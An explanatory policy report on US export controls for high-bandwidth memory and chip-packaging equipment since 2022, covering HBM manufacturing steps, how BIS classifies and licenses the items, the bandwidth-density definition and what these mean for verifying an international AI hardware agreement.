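# Export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-packaging equipment since 2022

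## High-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and how export controls work

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a fast form of computer memory made of stacked DRAM dies, which are small pieces of silicon that carry memory circuits. Metal connections running through the silicon join the dies. The stack sits beside a processor inside one package. Advanced packaging joins several dies, such as a processor and its HBM stacks, into one closely connected device. Almost every leading AI chip depends on both HBM and advanced packaging.

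The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some of the equipment used to make it. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and memory, have their own export controls, and Washington has pressed them to match the American ones. These controls aim to keep goods from a rival, but their history is also relevant to an international agreement under which countries would limit AI hardware and let others check that they had done so. Both the controls and such an agreement need written definitions of HBM and packaging tools that an exporter or inspector can apply.

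HBM matters because of its bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can pass to a processor in a given time. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a powerful processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, gives 2,048 to 2,560 gigabytes per second for one stack of HBM4, the newest generation in production, compared with about 3 for a single chip of ordinary DDR5 memory. Most of the difference comes from the number of data connections, which is four on the DDR5 chip and 2,048 on the HBM4 stack. At 8 gigabits per second each, the stack's connections carry 2,048 gigabytes per second. That many wires need finer spacing than a circuit board allows, so the memory has to sit on silicon, millimetres from the processor.

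### From memory wafer to AI accelerator

Chipmakers build circuits on a wafer, the silicon disc from which dies are cut, in the front-end stage, then thin, cut, stack, join, package and test the dies in the back-end stage. SK hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM, says the back-end has become more important as circuits get close to the limit of how small they can be made. HBM production involves both stages because its through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical metal connections, are started in the front-end but become usable only in the back-end.

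In the sequence that SK hynix describes, the DRAM plant starts making the vias after it has built the transistors and before it adds the metal wiring. A plasma etcher cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulating oxide and a thin metal barrier, and an electroplating tool fills it with copper. A polishing machine removes the surplus copper from the surface, and the plant then adds the wiring. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), an article from the US toolmaker Applied Materials, describes a plating system that fills vias less than 3 microns across and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. The vias stop partway through the wafer, so the copper doesn't reach the back until the silicon beneath it is removed.

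The wafer needs support while it is thinned, so a temporary bonder glues it face down to a carrier wafer before a grinder removes silicon from the exposed back. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2018) gave the remaining thickness as 50 microns. Hsu puts the core dies of a 16-high HBM4 stack at 20 to 25 microns, because the whole stack has to fit within 775 microns.

The grinder should stop before it reaches the copper. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* explains that copper spreads quickly through silicon and makes current leak. Copper also fouls the grinding wheel, which smears it onto the next wafers. Engineers therefore need to know how deep the vias run so they can grind to just short of them. They then expose the copper ends with a gentler tool, either a polisher or an etcher, in a step called via reveal. The laboratory process in *Fabrication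 and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* thins and polishes the silicon until the copper shows.

Deposition and plating tools then add insulation and solder bumps to the back of the wafer. Silicon this thin curls because the films on its two faces pull unequally. Semiconductor Digest reported that a die 9 millimetres square bowed by up to 40 microns, nearly its own thickness.

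A debonder releases the carrier, a dicing saw cuts the wafer into dies, and a bonder stacks them on a base wafer, whose dies become the bottom layer of each stack. According to Hsu, the three manufacturers stack the dies differently. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and use a thermocompression bonder, which joins each die with heat and pressure. SK hynix melts all the solder joints of a stack at once in an oven and fills the gaps with moulding compound. This is quicker, but for 12-high stacks SK hynix has added a thermocompression step, at lower temperature and stress, to set each layer before the final melt. The likely successor is the hybrid bonder, which joins copper to copper and oxide to oxide without solder bumps. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix sees hybrid bonding as the way to build stacks of 20 or more dies.

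The memory maker seals the stacks by moulding, grinds them again to their final height and saws them apart. It then tests every stack, because a bad one would waste the expensive package around it. The finished stacks are shipped to the company that will mount them beside a processor, so HBM crosses borders as a separate product.

Mounting happens at a packaging site, which assembles dies into finished devices. The usual method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps. TSMC first makes an interposer, a slab of silicon with wiring and vias but no transistors, using etching, deposition and plating tools much like those in a DRAM plant. A flip-chip bonder places the processor and the HBM stacks on it, and an oven melts the solder. Resin fills the gaps and covers the dies. A grinder thins the interposer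 to about 100 microns to reveal its vias, a saw cuts the packages apart, and another flip-chip step attaches each package to the substrate that connects it to a circuit board.

Independent packaging contractors, which the industry calls OSATs, do similar work. But Patel and colleagues point out that two of the largest, ASE and Amkor, have to buy the interposer from a foundry, because making one takes front-end tools. "Packaging equipment" is therefore a loose category. Memory plants and packaging sites both use etchers, plating tools and polishers, and chipmakers also use some TSV tools to make older, unrestricted chips.

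### How a US export control works

Suppose Samsung wants to sell advanced HBM from South Korea to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips. CSIS noted that when the December 2024 rules came out, Huawei was getting HBM from all three manufacturers, most notably Samsung. Whether the US rules allow such a sale depends on several questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover only items "subject to" them. Goods of US origin qualify wherever they are. Foreign goods qualify if US content makes up enough of their value, in most cases more than 25 percent, or if they meet a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Samsung makes its HBM with US equipment, so the memory falls under US law even if it never enters the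 United States.

The exporter then has to classify the item. The Commerce Control List gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090.c, the number for HBM, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods. Chipmaking equipment has numbers beginning 3B, software 3D and technology 3E. An item under US jurisdiction that fits no entry is classed as EAR99, which has the lightest controls.

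Each entry lists reasons for control, which determine which destinations need a licence. HBM needs one for Macau and Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The licence requirement is a country-wide control, meaning that it applies whoever in the country receives the item. For advanced HBM, it also applies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries when they operate elsewhere, so Huawei could not avoid the requirement by buying the stacks through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

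The lightest tier of control, which exporters call "anti-terrorism only", requires a licence for a handful of destinations such as Iran and North Korea. China is not among them, so most sales of these items to Chinese customers need no licence. The tier matters a good deal for packaging because it includes ECCN 3B991, a broad entry for chipmaking equipment that the stricter entries don't cover.

A weakly controlled item can still need a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows, for example that a machine will help make advanced-node integrated circuits (chips that pass certain technical thresholds) in China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) specifies that knowledge includes "reason to know", so an exporter cannot avoid the controls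 by not asking. The Entity List names organisations, such as Huawei, to which exports need a licence. BIS also publishes red flags, which are circumstances that require the exporter to investigate further. One red flag in BIS's briefing slides, *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), is a plant that makes only older chips ordering equipment designed for advanced ones.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an end-use control in force since 19 November, requires a licence for AI chips going to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule does not cover HBM sold on its own. All end-use controls work only as well as the exporter's information. CSIS put the number of BIS staff overseeing trillions of dollars of exports at a few hundred, and much of the checking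 falls to companies that want to make the sale.

If a licence is necessary, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. If none applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a published review policy. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which applies to Samsung's sale to Huawei. The HBM "ban" reported in newspapers is legally a licence requirement combined with this presumption. The distinction matters in practice because a government can loosen or tighten a review policy without changing the definition of the item.

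### Denying an item and counting it

An agreement to limit AI hardware would require counting some component, and HBM has two clear advantages for this. First, the number of stacks in each accelerator is known. Hsu lists five or six on Nvidia's Hopper processors and eight on the Blackwell generation, so a million stacks could equip at most 125,000 Blackwell packages. Second, few companies would have to report. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, describes HBM as a three-firm market and gives TSMC about 90 percent of advanced packaging. On an index that adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000, HBM scores 4,174 and advanced packaging scores 8,100, all of which comes from TSMC's share (90 squared).

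A count of stacks shows what a country has already made or bought, while a count of bonders, grinders and plating machines would indicate the most it could make next year. That maximum depends on how the machines are used. Semiconductor Digest reported an estimate that a thermocompression bonder stacking four dies could go from 1,700 to 3,500 units an hour if it only tacked the dies in place and a separate machine finished all the joints at once. An inspector who counted bonders without knowing the process could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Stack counts can mislead in a similar way, because one HBM4 stack has about twice the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack.

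Export controls license individual transactions and succeed when the goods never arrive; this kind of counting is not their main purpose. They do not limit what the destination country makes for itself, and they give it a reason to make more. In the December 2024 rule, BIS recorded that China had responded to the equipment controls by funding domestic toolmakers. Under an agreement, by contrast, the parties would keep their HBM and tools, declare them, and accept checks on the declarations. The agreement would have to cover domestic factories, or the totals would be of little use. Denying China a bonder achieves little if China can build its own, but inspectors could count a domestic bonder as easily as an imported one.

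A wide definition also has different drawbacks depending on whether listed machines are barred from export or only have to be declared. Every item on a list of barred exports loses somebody sales, so BIS tries to spare equipment for older chips. Declaring a machine involves paperwork and disclosing some confidential information, so companies might tolerate a longer list, although a company could value its secrecy more than the sale.

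US rules track some HBM shipments. According to BIS, exporters who use the licence exception for less advanced HBM must ship it directly to the packaging site and file reports. Those reports go only to the US government, and the buyer's country has no part in checking them.

### Main dates, October 2022 to December 2026

The rules have changed often and have sometimes been loosened. BIS suspended a 2025 rule on the affiliates of listed companies within six weeks of publishing it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later extended the suspension. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with US controls. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported on 2 December that five EU governments had joined the Netherlands in opposing the bill.

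| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes revised rules on AI chips and on chipmaking equipment |
| 4 April 2024 | BIS publishes corrections and clarifications |
| 2 December 2024 | Rule on HBM, further equipment and foreign-made tools takes effect, with 140 additions to the Entity List |
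| 31 December 2024 | Compliance date for the HBM controls and most of the equipment provisions |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule |
| 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule begins |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 |
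| 19 November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Early December 2026 | MATCH Act still a bill before Congress |

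## Why the 2022 and 2023 US equipment rules left packaging out

Some chipmaking equipment already needed a US licence for export to China before October 2022, when BIS added a list aimed at advanced chips. It lengthened that list a year later. Both times it chose machines that build transistors and wiring on a wafer, and none of the new entries named bonding, thinning or stacking tools. BIS also excluded packaging from its main end-use rule. It explained only some of these choices.

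### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added three main entries to the Commerce Control List. ECCN 3A090 covers high-performance chips, 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain them, and 3B090 covered chipmaking equipment. All three came under a country-wide control for China, with a presumption of denial for most license applications. None of the three entries covered HBM sold on its own.

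The 2022 equipment entry was short, and its eleven paragraphs all described machines that deposit thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, for a chip's transistors and wiring (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023). In 2022, BIS expected the entry to produce about 50 extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chips and computers.

The rule also contained end-use controls. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knew the item would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab (chip factory) that made advanced chips. Advanced chips were logic chips with non-planar transistors or made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, NAND memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to ship or service foreign-made items for such fabs.

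Packaging came up in two places. BIS repeatedly described the chips of concern as "packaged or unpackaged", which refers to the state of the chip, not the machines that package it. BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, that let companies headquartered outside China and certain other countries keep sending controlled chips to China for assembly, inspection and testing, provided the chips were ultimately for customers elsewhere. BIS was treating China's assembly and test plants as part of other countries' supply chains, which it did not want to disrupt. It later reported that only a small group of companies had used the licence.

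### The 2023 equipment list

In October 2023 BIS removed 3B090, moved versions of ten of its eleven paragraphs into the older equipment entry 3B001, and added many more. It put inspection tools for certain lithography masks in 3B002. BIS said using existing entries would make compliance and enforcement easier. It also expected the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, to adopt the same items.

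The list begins with epitaxy, which grows a crystalline layer on the wafer. The new paragraph covers tools that grow silicon or silicon-germanium at 685°C or below, have a pre-cleaning chamber, and keep the wafer in a vacuum or inert gas between steps.

The next four descriptions cover etchers. Two are for tools, one dry and one wet, that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. BIS linked the dry version to gate-all-around transistors, which need sideways etching. Another is for tools that cut holes in insulating material less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. A 3-micron via in an HBM die falls outside that description because it is 30 times as wide as the limit and runs through silicon, not insulating material.

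The remaining etch description is broader. It covers any directional dry etcher that has a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. BIS justified it on the grounds that leading-edge transistors need clean vertical edges, but it specifies no hole size or material. A via etcher with all three features would fit the description, although BIS did not write entries specifically for via etching until 2024.

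Deposition equipment has the longest group of controls, with sixteen paragraphs. Most concern the metal contacts and lowest wiring layers, which BIS called the smallest and most critical on the chip. Others cover insulating films, including those that fill gaps of less than 25 nanometres between metal lines. The only plating paragraph is for cobalt, but memory makers fill the vias in HBM with copper, so that paragraph did not cover ordinary via-plating tools.

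In lithography, BIS added scanners that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and align one layer with the next to within 2.4 nanometres. The rule gives a formula for the smallest feature:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, a 45-nanometre feature requires an aperture of at least 1.07. The aperture of a lens in air cannot exceed 1, so the paragraph covers immersion scanners, which put liquid between the lens and the wafer. Other paragraphs cover masks, protective covers and light-sensitive coatings for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses much shorter wavelengths.

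The annealing paragraph covers vacuum tools that cause copper wiring, or cobalt and tungsten fill, to flow enough to close small voids. Packaging plants also "reflow" metal, but they melt solder between dies. The cleaning paragraphs cover tools that strip oxide and residue from a wafer or wash wafers one at a time. BIS noted that it did not intend the wet-cleaning paragraph to cover polishing machines that also wash and dry the wafer. In packaging, HBM makers can use polishers to expose the copper ends of the vias.

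### The reasons BIS gave

BIS described the listed equipment as "essential" to producing advanced-node chips. It had determined that the new items were, "with limited exceptions", used only to make logic chips that had non-planar transistors or were produced at 16/14 nanometres or below. It also called its approach "calibrated" and compared it to a scalpel, interfering with trade no more than national security required.

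BIS applied these principles when it revised the list after public comment. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 list covered a type of tungsten deposition tool that chipmakers had used for more than two decades on chips at 90 nanometres and above, so BIS narrowed that paragraph. It dropped another paragraph, on cobalt deposition, after hearing that the same tools were widely used for 65-nanometre chips. In many paragraphs it replaced "capable of" with wording such as "designed for", because a machine sold for older chips might be capable of advanced work. But it rejected some requests to narrow the list.

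A bonder or grinder would have trouble passing such a test. A thermocompression bonder can join dies from an old production line as well as a new one, so controlling it would affect sales to makers of unrestricted chips. This is probably much of the reason the rules left these machines out, but that is an inference. BIS never applied the test to them in either rule, and none of the 63 topics under which it answered comments in 2023 concerned bonding, thinning or HBM.

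BIS may also have overlooked packaging. In the December 2024 rule, it acknowledged that its old DRAM threshold had failed to capture HBM, which it now called crucial to frontier AI. But it made no similar admission about packaging tools, and its repeated references to packaging show that it had at least considered the stage.

There is less evidence that BIS left packaging out as part of a bargain with allies. BIS did consider foreign supply when it drew up the list. It justified the new etch entries partly on the ground that only Wassenaar members supplied such precise equipment, and it said it was acting in anticipation of a multilateral agreement. But neither rule mentions any ally's request to keep bonders or grinders off the list. Governments rarely publish such requests, so a bargain can't be ruled out.

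Counting only machines that exclusively serve advanced chips would be a poor rule for an international agreement. Inspectors estimating how much HBM a country could make would care about any bonder that can stack it, even one used mostly for other products.

### The exclusion of back-end steps

The 2022 end-use control was potentially much wider than the equipment list. It applied to any item used in "production" at an advanced fab, and US export rules define production to include assembly and testing. Read literally, it required a licence for a tester or bonder going to such a fab, though the new equipment entry covered neither.

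Makers of test equipment objected. One told BIS that it made no sense to control its machines based on where they were installed, since they did not affect the features that made a chip advanced. BIS agreed. Another company argued that testing was not production at all. BIS rejected that argument but gave the company much of what it wanted by excluding packaging, assembly, testing and other back-end work from "production" in the control on advanced fabs, as long as the work did not change the chip's "technology level." BIS put the same exclusion in the rule on US citizens and companies.

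The exclusion became more important because BIS widened the control in the same rule. The 2022 version applied to a "semiconductor fabrication" facility, while the 2023 version applied to any facility where production of advanced-node chips occurs. Without the exclusion, the control might have covered a plant that only packaged advanced chips. An exporter of listed chipmaking equipment also normally needed a licence if it could not tell whether a Chinese plant made advanced chips. Under the exclusion, if the machine was only for back-end work, the exporter did not have to find out.

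BIS did not define "technology level", and told exporters who were unsure to ask for an advisory opinion. For HBM, the answer in 2023 was probably favourable to the exporter, because stacking DRAM dies does not change their half-pitch, which was then the measure of an advanced DRAM chip. This reasoning did not extend to making the vias, because the DRAM plant etches and fills them before it adds the wiring.

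The best evidence that industry influenced the treatment of packaging concerns test equipment. Companies asked BIS to exclude back-end work, and BIS wrote an exclusion broad enough to cover bonders too. But the order of events is unclear, because BIS had already announced its position in guidance posted on 25 January 2023, nine months before it published its replies.

### The front-end qualifier and its removal

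In 2022 BIS introduced a separate end-use control that required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that would help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. It feared that the limits on supplying advanced fabs would lose their effect if China could build its own equipment. BIS later confirmed that the control covered unlisted goods going into a new machine; a commenter had given screws and tubing as examples.

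In 2023, BIS narrowed the control to cover only exported items that were on the Commerce Control List and would be used to build "front-end integrated circuit production equipment" or parts for it. A test-equipment company had complained that the 2022 version hurt its US suppliers, which shipped parts to China for its machines. BIS agreed that the principle behind excluding back-end steps should apply here too. It refused to exempt equipment for older chips, because many front-end tools can make both old and advanced ones.

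BIS defined front-end equipment as equipment for the stages between a blank wafer and a completed one, with the finished circuits still on the wafer. The control therefore covered US parts for a Chinese machine that etched vias, but not for one that only stacked separate dies. Wafer thinning is harder to classify because the grinder works on a whole wafer whose circuits are already finished, yet HBM's vias are unusable until the wafer is thinned. Polishers and plating tools were not excluded because they serve both stages, and the front-end qualifier excluded only equipment used exclusively for back-end work or outside chip production.

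In December 2024 BIS removed the qualifier, giving two reasons. Compliance would be simpler because exporters would no longer have to decide whether their customer was building a front-end or a back-end machine. The change would also address diversion. Some control list entries contain both kinds of machine, so a Chinese toolmaker could order parts supposedly for a back-end machine and put them into a front-end machine under the same entry. After the change, a supplier needed a licence in either case.

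Neither reason depends on packaging tools being dangerous in themselves. BIS still invited industry to identify entries with no front-end use, which it might then exclude. Removing the qualifier also did not create a licence requirement for finished bonders shipped to Chinese packaging sites, because this control covers supplies for building machines. BIS had found that a boundary between production stages is difficult to enforce when the same parts, and sometimes the same machines, are used on both sides of it. A treaty that defined packaging equipment by production stage would face the same difficulty, although a misclassified machine would go uncounted rather than unlicensed.

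## How the December 2024 rule defines high-bandwidth memory

HBM was easier for BIS to define than the production stages of packaging tools, because HBM moves far more data through a small area than other memory does, and an exporter can express that as a number. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the December 2024 rule added eight entries to the Commerce Control List and revised eight others. The rule put the HBM definition in a new paragraph, 3A090.c, of an entry that already covered AI processors.

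BIS wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. It could do this by controlling only the memory because HBM is shipped separately from processors, as Grunewald and Akula point out in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

### Bandwidth divided by area

The paragraph covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

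memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

For a bare stack, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the stack itself. If the stack is inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package.

BIS chose to limit bandwidth density because a chip designer could have avoided a simpler limit, on the bandwidth of each stack, by using a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the limit had been 300 gigabytes per second per stack, for example, a stack of 100 square millimetres that supplied 400 would have needed a licence, but two stacks of 50 square millimetres that supplied 200 each would not, even though together they would take up the same space and supply the same total bandwidth. All three stacks have a density of 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so the actual rule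 treats them alike.

The drawback of this choice is that density does not measure quantity. A small stack and a large one can have the same density, so an inspector can use the definition to identify an item as HBM but not to determine how much AI hardware it could support. An agreement that limited HBM would need a second measure, such as total bandwidth or capacity, or a count of stacks by generation.

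JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, publishes specifications for HBM. Under a technical note to 3A090.c, DRAM chips count as HBM whether or not they meet those specifications, provided their memory bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS did not explain this, but the likely reason is that a manufacturer could otherwise avoid the definition by changing the interface. The number of standard designs is also growing, and Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* covers two variants of the newest generation alone.

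BIS also did not specify how the memory must be built. The definition sets no minimum number of dies and does not mention through-silicon vias or bonding. A single DRAM die would qualify if it could reach the threshold, but stacking many dies would not be enough on its own. The note refers only to DRAM, so it is less clear whether the definition would cover another type of memory with the same bandwidth density.

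### How far HBM is above the threshold

According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold, but it did not publish the calculation. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* said that the stack areas behind the figures were unknown. Even without those areas, dividing a device's bandwidth by 2 gives the minimum area it would need to fall outside the definition.

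Bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each in gigabits per second, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Lapedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, gives 1,024 connections for HBM. HBM4 has twice as many. The table combines these connection counts with typical speeds for each type of memory. Its last column assumes an area of 100 square millimetres for every device, only to make them comparable.

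| Memory | Data connections | Gigabits per second, each | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) | Density if the area were 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 154 | 3.1 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2 | 410 | 205 | 4.1 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 410 | 8.2 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,178 | 589 | 11.8 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 20.5 |
| GDDR7 chip | 32 | 32 | 128 | 64 | 1.3 |
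| LPDDR5X package | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | 34 | 0.7 |
| DDR5 chip | 4 | about 6 | about 3 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

An HBM3E stack would have to cover almost 600 square millimetres to fall outside the definition. An HBM2 stack at the speed shown would come close to falling outside it at 150 square millimetres, compared with the assumed 100, and slower versions would do so at smaller areas.

GDDR, the memory made for graphics cards, comes closest to meeting the definition. The GDDR7 chip in the table would need to fit into less than 64 square millimetres to count as HBM, and its usual package is more than twice that size. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, is further away. Both are getting faster, and SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom CPO* (2026) covers new GDDR7 and LPDDR6 designs presented at this year's main chip-design conference. But a GDDR device with 32 connections and an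 area of 100 square millimetres would need 50 gigabits per second on each connection to reach a density of 2. For now the threshold falls in a gap between product types, so BIS could expect it not to cover consumer memory.

A custom stack could fall inside or outside the definition. With 1,024 connections and an area of 100 square millimetres, it would cross the threshold at about 1.6 gigabits per second per connection, a quarter of the HBM3 speed. A stack well behind the current generation could therefore still legally count as HBM. With 256 connections at 6 gigabits per second, a stack of the same area would supply 192 gigabytes per second and have a density of 1.92, just outside the definition.

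In cases that close, the result could depend on how bandwidth is measured. The technical notes for AI processors require exporters to use the theoretical maximum speed and to assume that it is the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. The HBM note has no such instruction. An inspector could measure a stack's area directly but would have to take its bandwidth from a data sheet or a test, and the stack might run more slowly in one product than its rated speed. HBM3 exceeds the threshold several times over, so these differences don't affect whether it is covered.

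The licence requirement begins above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The figure of 3.3, which The Next Platform presented as the limit for memory going to China, is the ceiling for a licence exception with strict conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*.

### Who can expect a licence

The licence requirement for HBM going to Macau and the D:5 countries also covers transfers between users there. BIS applies a presumption of approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, and a presumption of denial otherwise. For example, if two packaging sites in the same Chinese city ordered identical stacks, the Korean-owned site could expect a licence and the Chinese-owned site a refusal.

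Exporters must still apply for a licence, and approval is not automatic. The application gives the US government a record of the sale even when it has no objection. Exporters of physical goods must also write the classification on the commercial invoice, listing 3A090.c separately from the two paragraphs that cover processors. The licence requirement extends to software and technology for HBM, so a memory maker cannot freely send a Chinese company the know-how instead of the memory stacks.

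Outside the D:5 countries and Macau, HBM faces fewer licence requirements than AI processors. The 2023 rules required licences for processors going to two further groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, but BIS did not extend that requirement to HBM. HBM can therefore go to the other D:1 and D:4 countries without a licence unless another control applies. The main such control requires a licence if the exporter knows that the HBM is for a Chinese-headquartered company abroad. BIS reviews those applications under its existing policy for AI chips.

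The US claims jurisdiction over Korean-made stacks under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. BIS created the rule in October 2022 for processors, and it now also covers 3A090.c. The rule can apply if the memory is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if at least one major piece of equipment in the plant that made it is such a product.

BIS indicated how often that condition is met when it discussed a related rule for chipmaking equipment. It concluded that US tools are so common in chip plants that companies can presume any integrated circuit has passed through at least one. It added that, for these purposes, making a chip includes assembling, testing and packaging it. A manufacturer that bought all its etching and deposition tools elsewhere could therefore still bring its HBM under US law by using an American machine for one of those later steps. This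 reach is very wide on paper, but it is weakest over manufacturers that need no more American equipment or goodwill, because BIS has little leverage over them.

The 2024 rule also accommodated existing supply chains by adding HBM to a general licence for goods that pass through restricted countries but are used elsewhere. For HBM built into other products, BIS relaxed the condition on where the final product is used, unless that product is itself a listed chip or computer. BIS explained that some HBM may end up in consumer electronics that are of no concern for advanced AI. The HBM part of the licence was due to expire on 31 December 2026.

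### HBM that is already joined to a processor

Exporters do not classify an HBM stack separately once it is part of an AI accelerator. Under the technical note, 3A090.c does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if the package's dominant function is processing. Exporters classify the whole device instead, usually by its computing performance.

The first of the processor paragraphs, 3A090.a, covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Chips that score at least 1,600 can also qualify if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers a band of less powerful chips. None of these calculations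 includes the speed of the attached memory.

This follows a general principle of US export law that a part built into a machine takes the machine's classification. BIS said it was concerned about HBM exported on its own, which a buyer could mount beside a processor of its choice, and that the controls on finished devices were sufficient for HBM already built into them. It applied the same reasoning to licence exceptions. HBM exported on its own is not eligible for two exceptions open to some AI chips, because it might be diverted into other products, but a chip that qualifies for those exceptions remains eligible even if it contains HBM.

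The exclusion needed a limit because HBM itself contains some logic in its base die, which connects the memory to other chips. If any logic were enough to make a stack a "co-packaged" device, a seller could argue that no complete stack was covered. The note therefore keeps HBM in 3A090.c when it is permanently attached to a logic chip that is designed as a control interface and contains a physical layer, the circuitry that sends and receives signals. Such a chip supports the memory, and a separate device does the computing.

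Between these two cases, the exporter has to judge which function is dominant, and BIS did not say how to measure dominance. The judgement is easy for an Nvidia accelerator or an ordinary HBM stack, but it would be harder for a stack whose base die also did some of the processor's calculations. There have been reports of misuse of the boundary. Grunewald and Akula describe significant gaps in the HBM controls more generally.

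The boundary would also cause trouble if an international agreement used it to count HBM. A country that mounted 80,000 declared stacks on 10,000 processors would appear to have no HBM left. Inspectors would need to record the number of stacks in finished devices, or count all HBM whether or not it was mounted on a processor. BIS doesn't need to do either, because it can apply a different test to each kind of product.

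### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The main changes since 2024 have concerned the chips used with HBM. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide for AI processors and computers, but not for HBM stacks shipped on their own. The following month, a correction in the Federal Register (2025) amended the licence table in 3A090 for the processors in paragraph .a.

In the same January, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also used HBM as a clue to a processor's purpose. BIS worried that chip designers were understating their products' performance to foundries, so it told foundries and packaging contractors to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. One way to do this is for the foundry or an approved contractor to package the chip and confirm that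 it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Packagers can check for HBM far more easily than they can work out a chip's performance from its design, which their contracts may forbid them to examine.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on exporting some finished chips to China and Macau. BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial, if the applicant meets certain conditions. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

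Here BIS used bandwidth rather than bandwidth density. It could do so because it counts all the memory on the chip together, so dividing that memory into smaller stacks makes no difference. A processor with six stacks could get about 1,080 gigabytes per second from each and stay under the limit. If each stack covered 100 square millimetres, its bandwidth density would be nearly 11 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, more than five times the level at which a stack exported on its own needs a licence.

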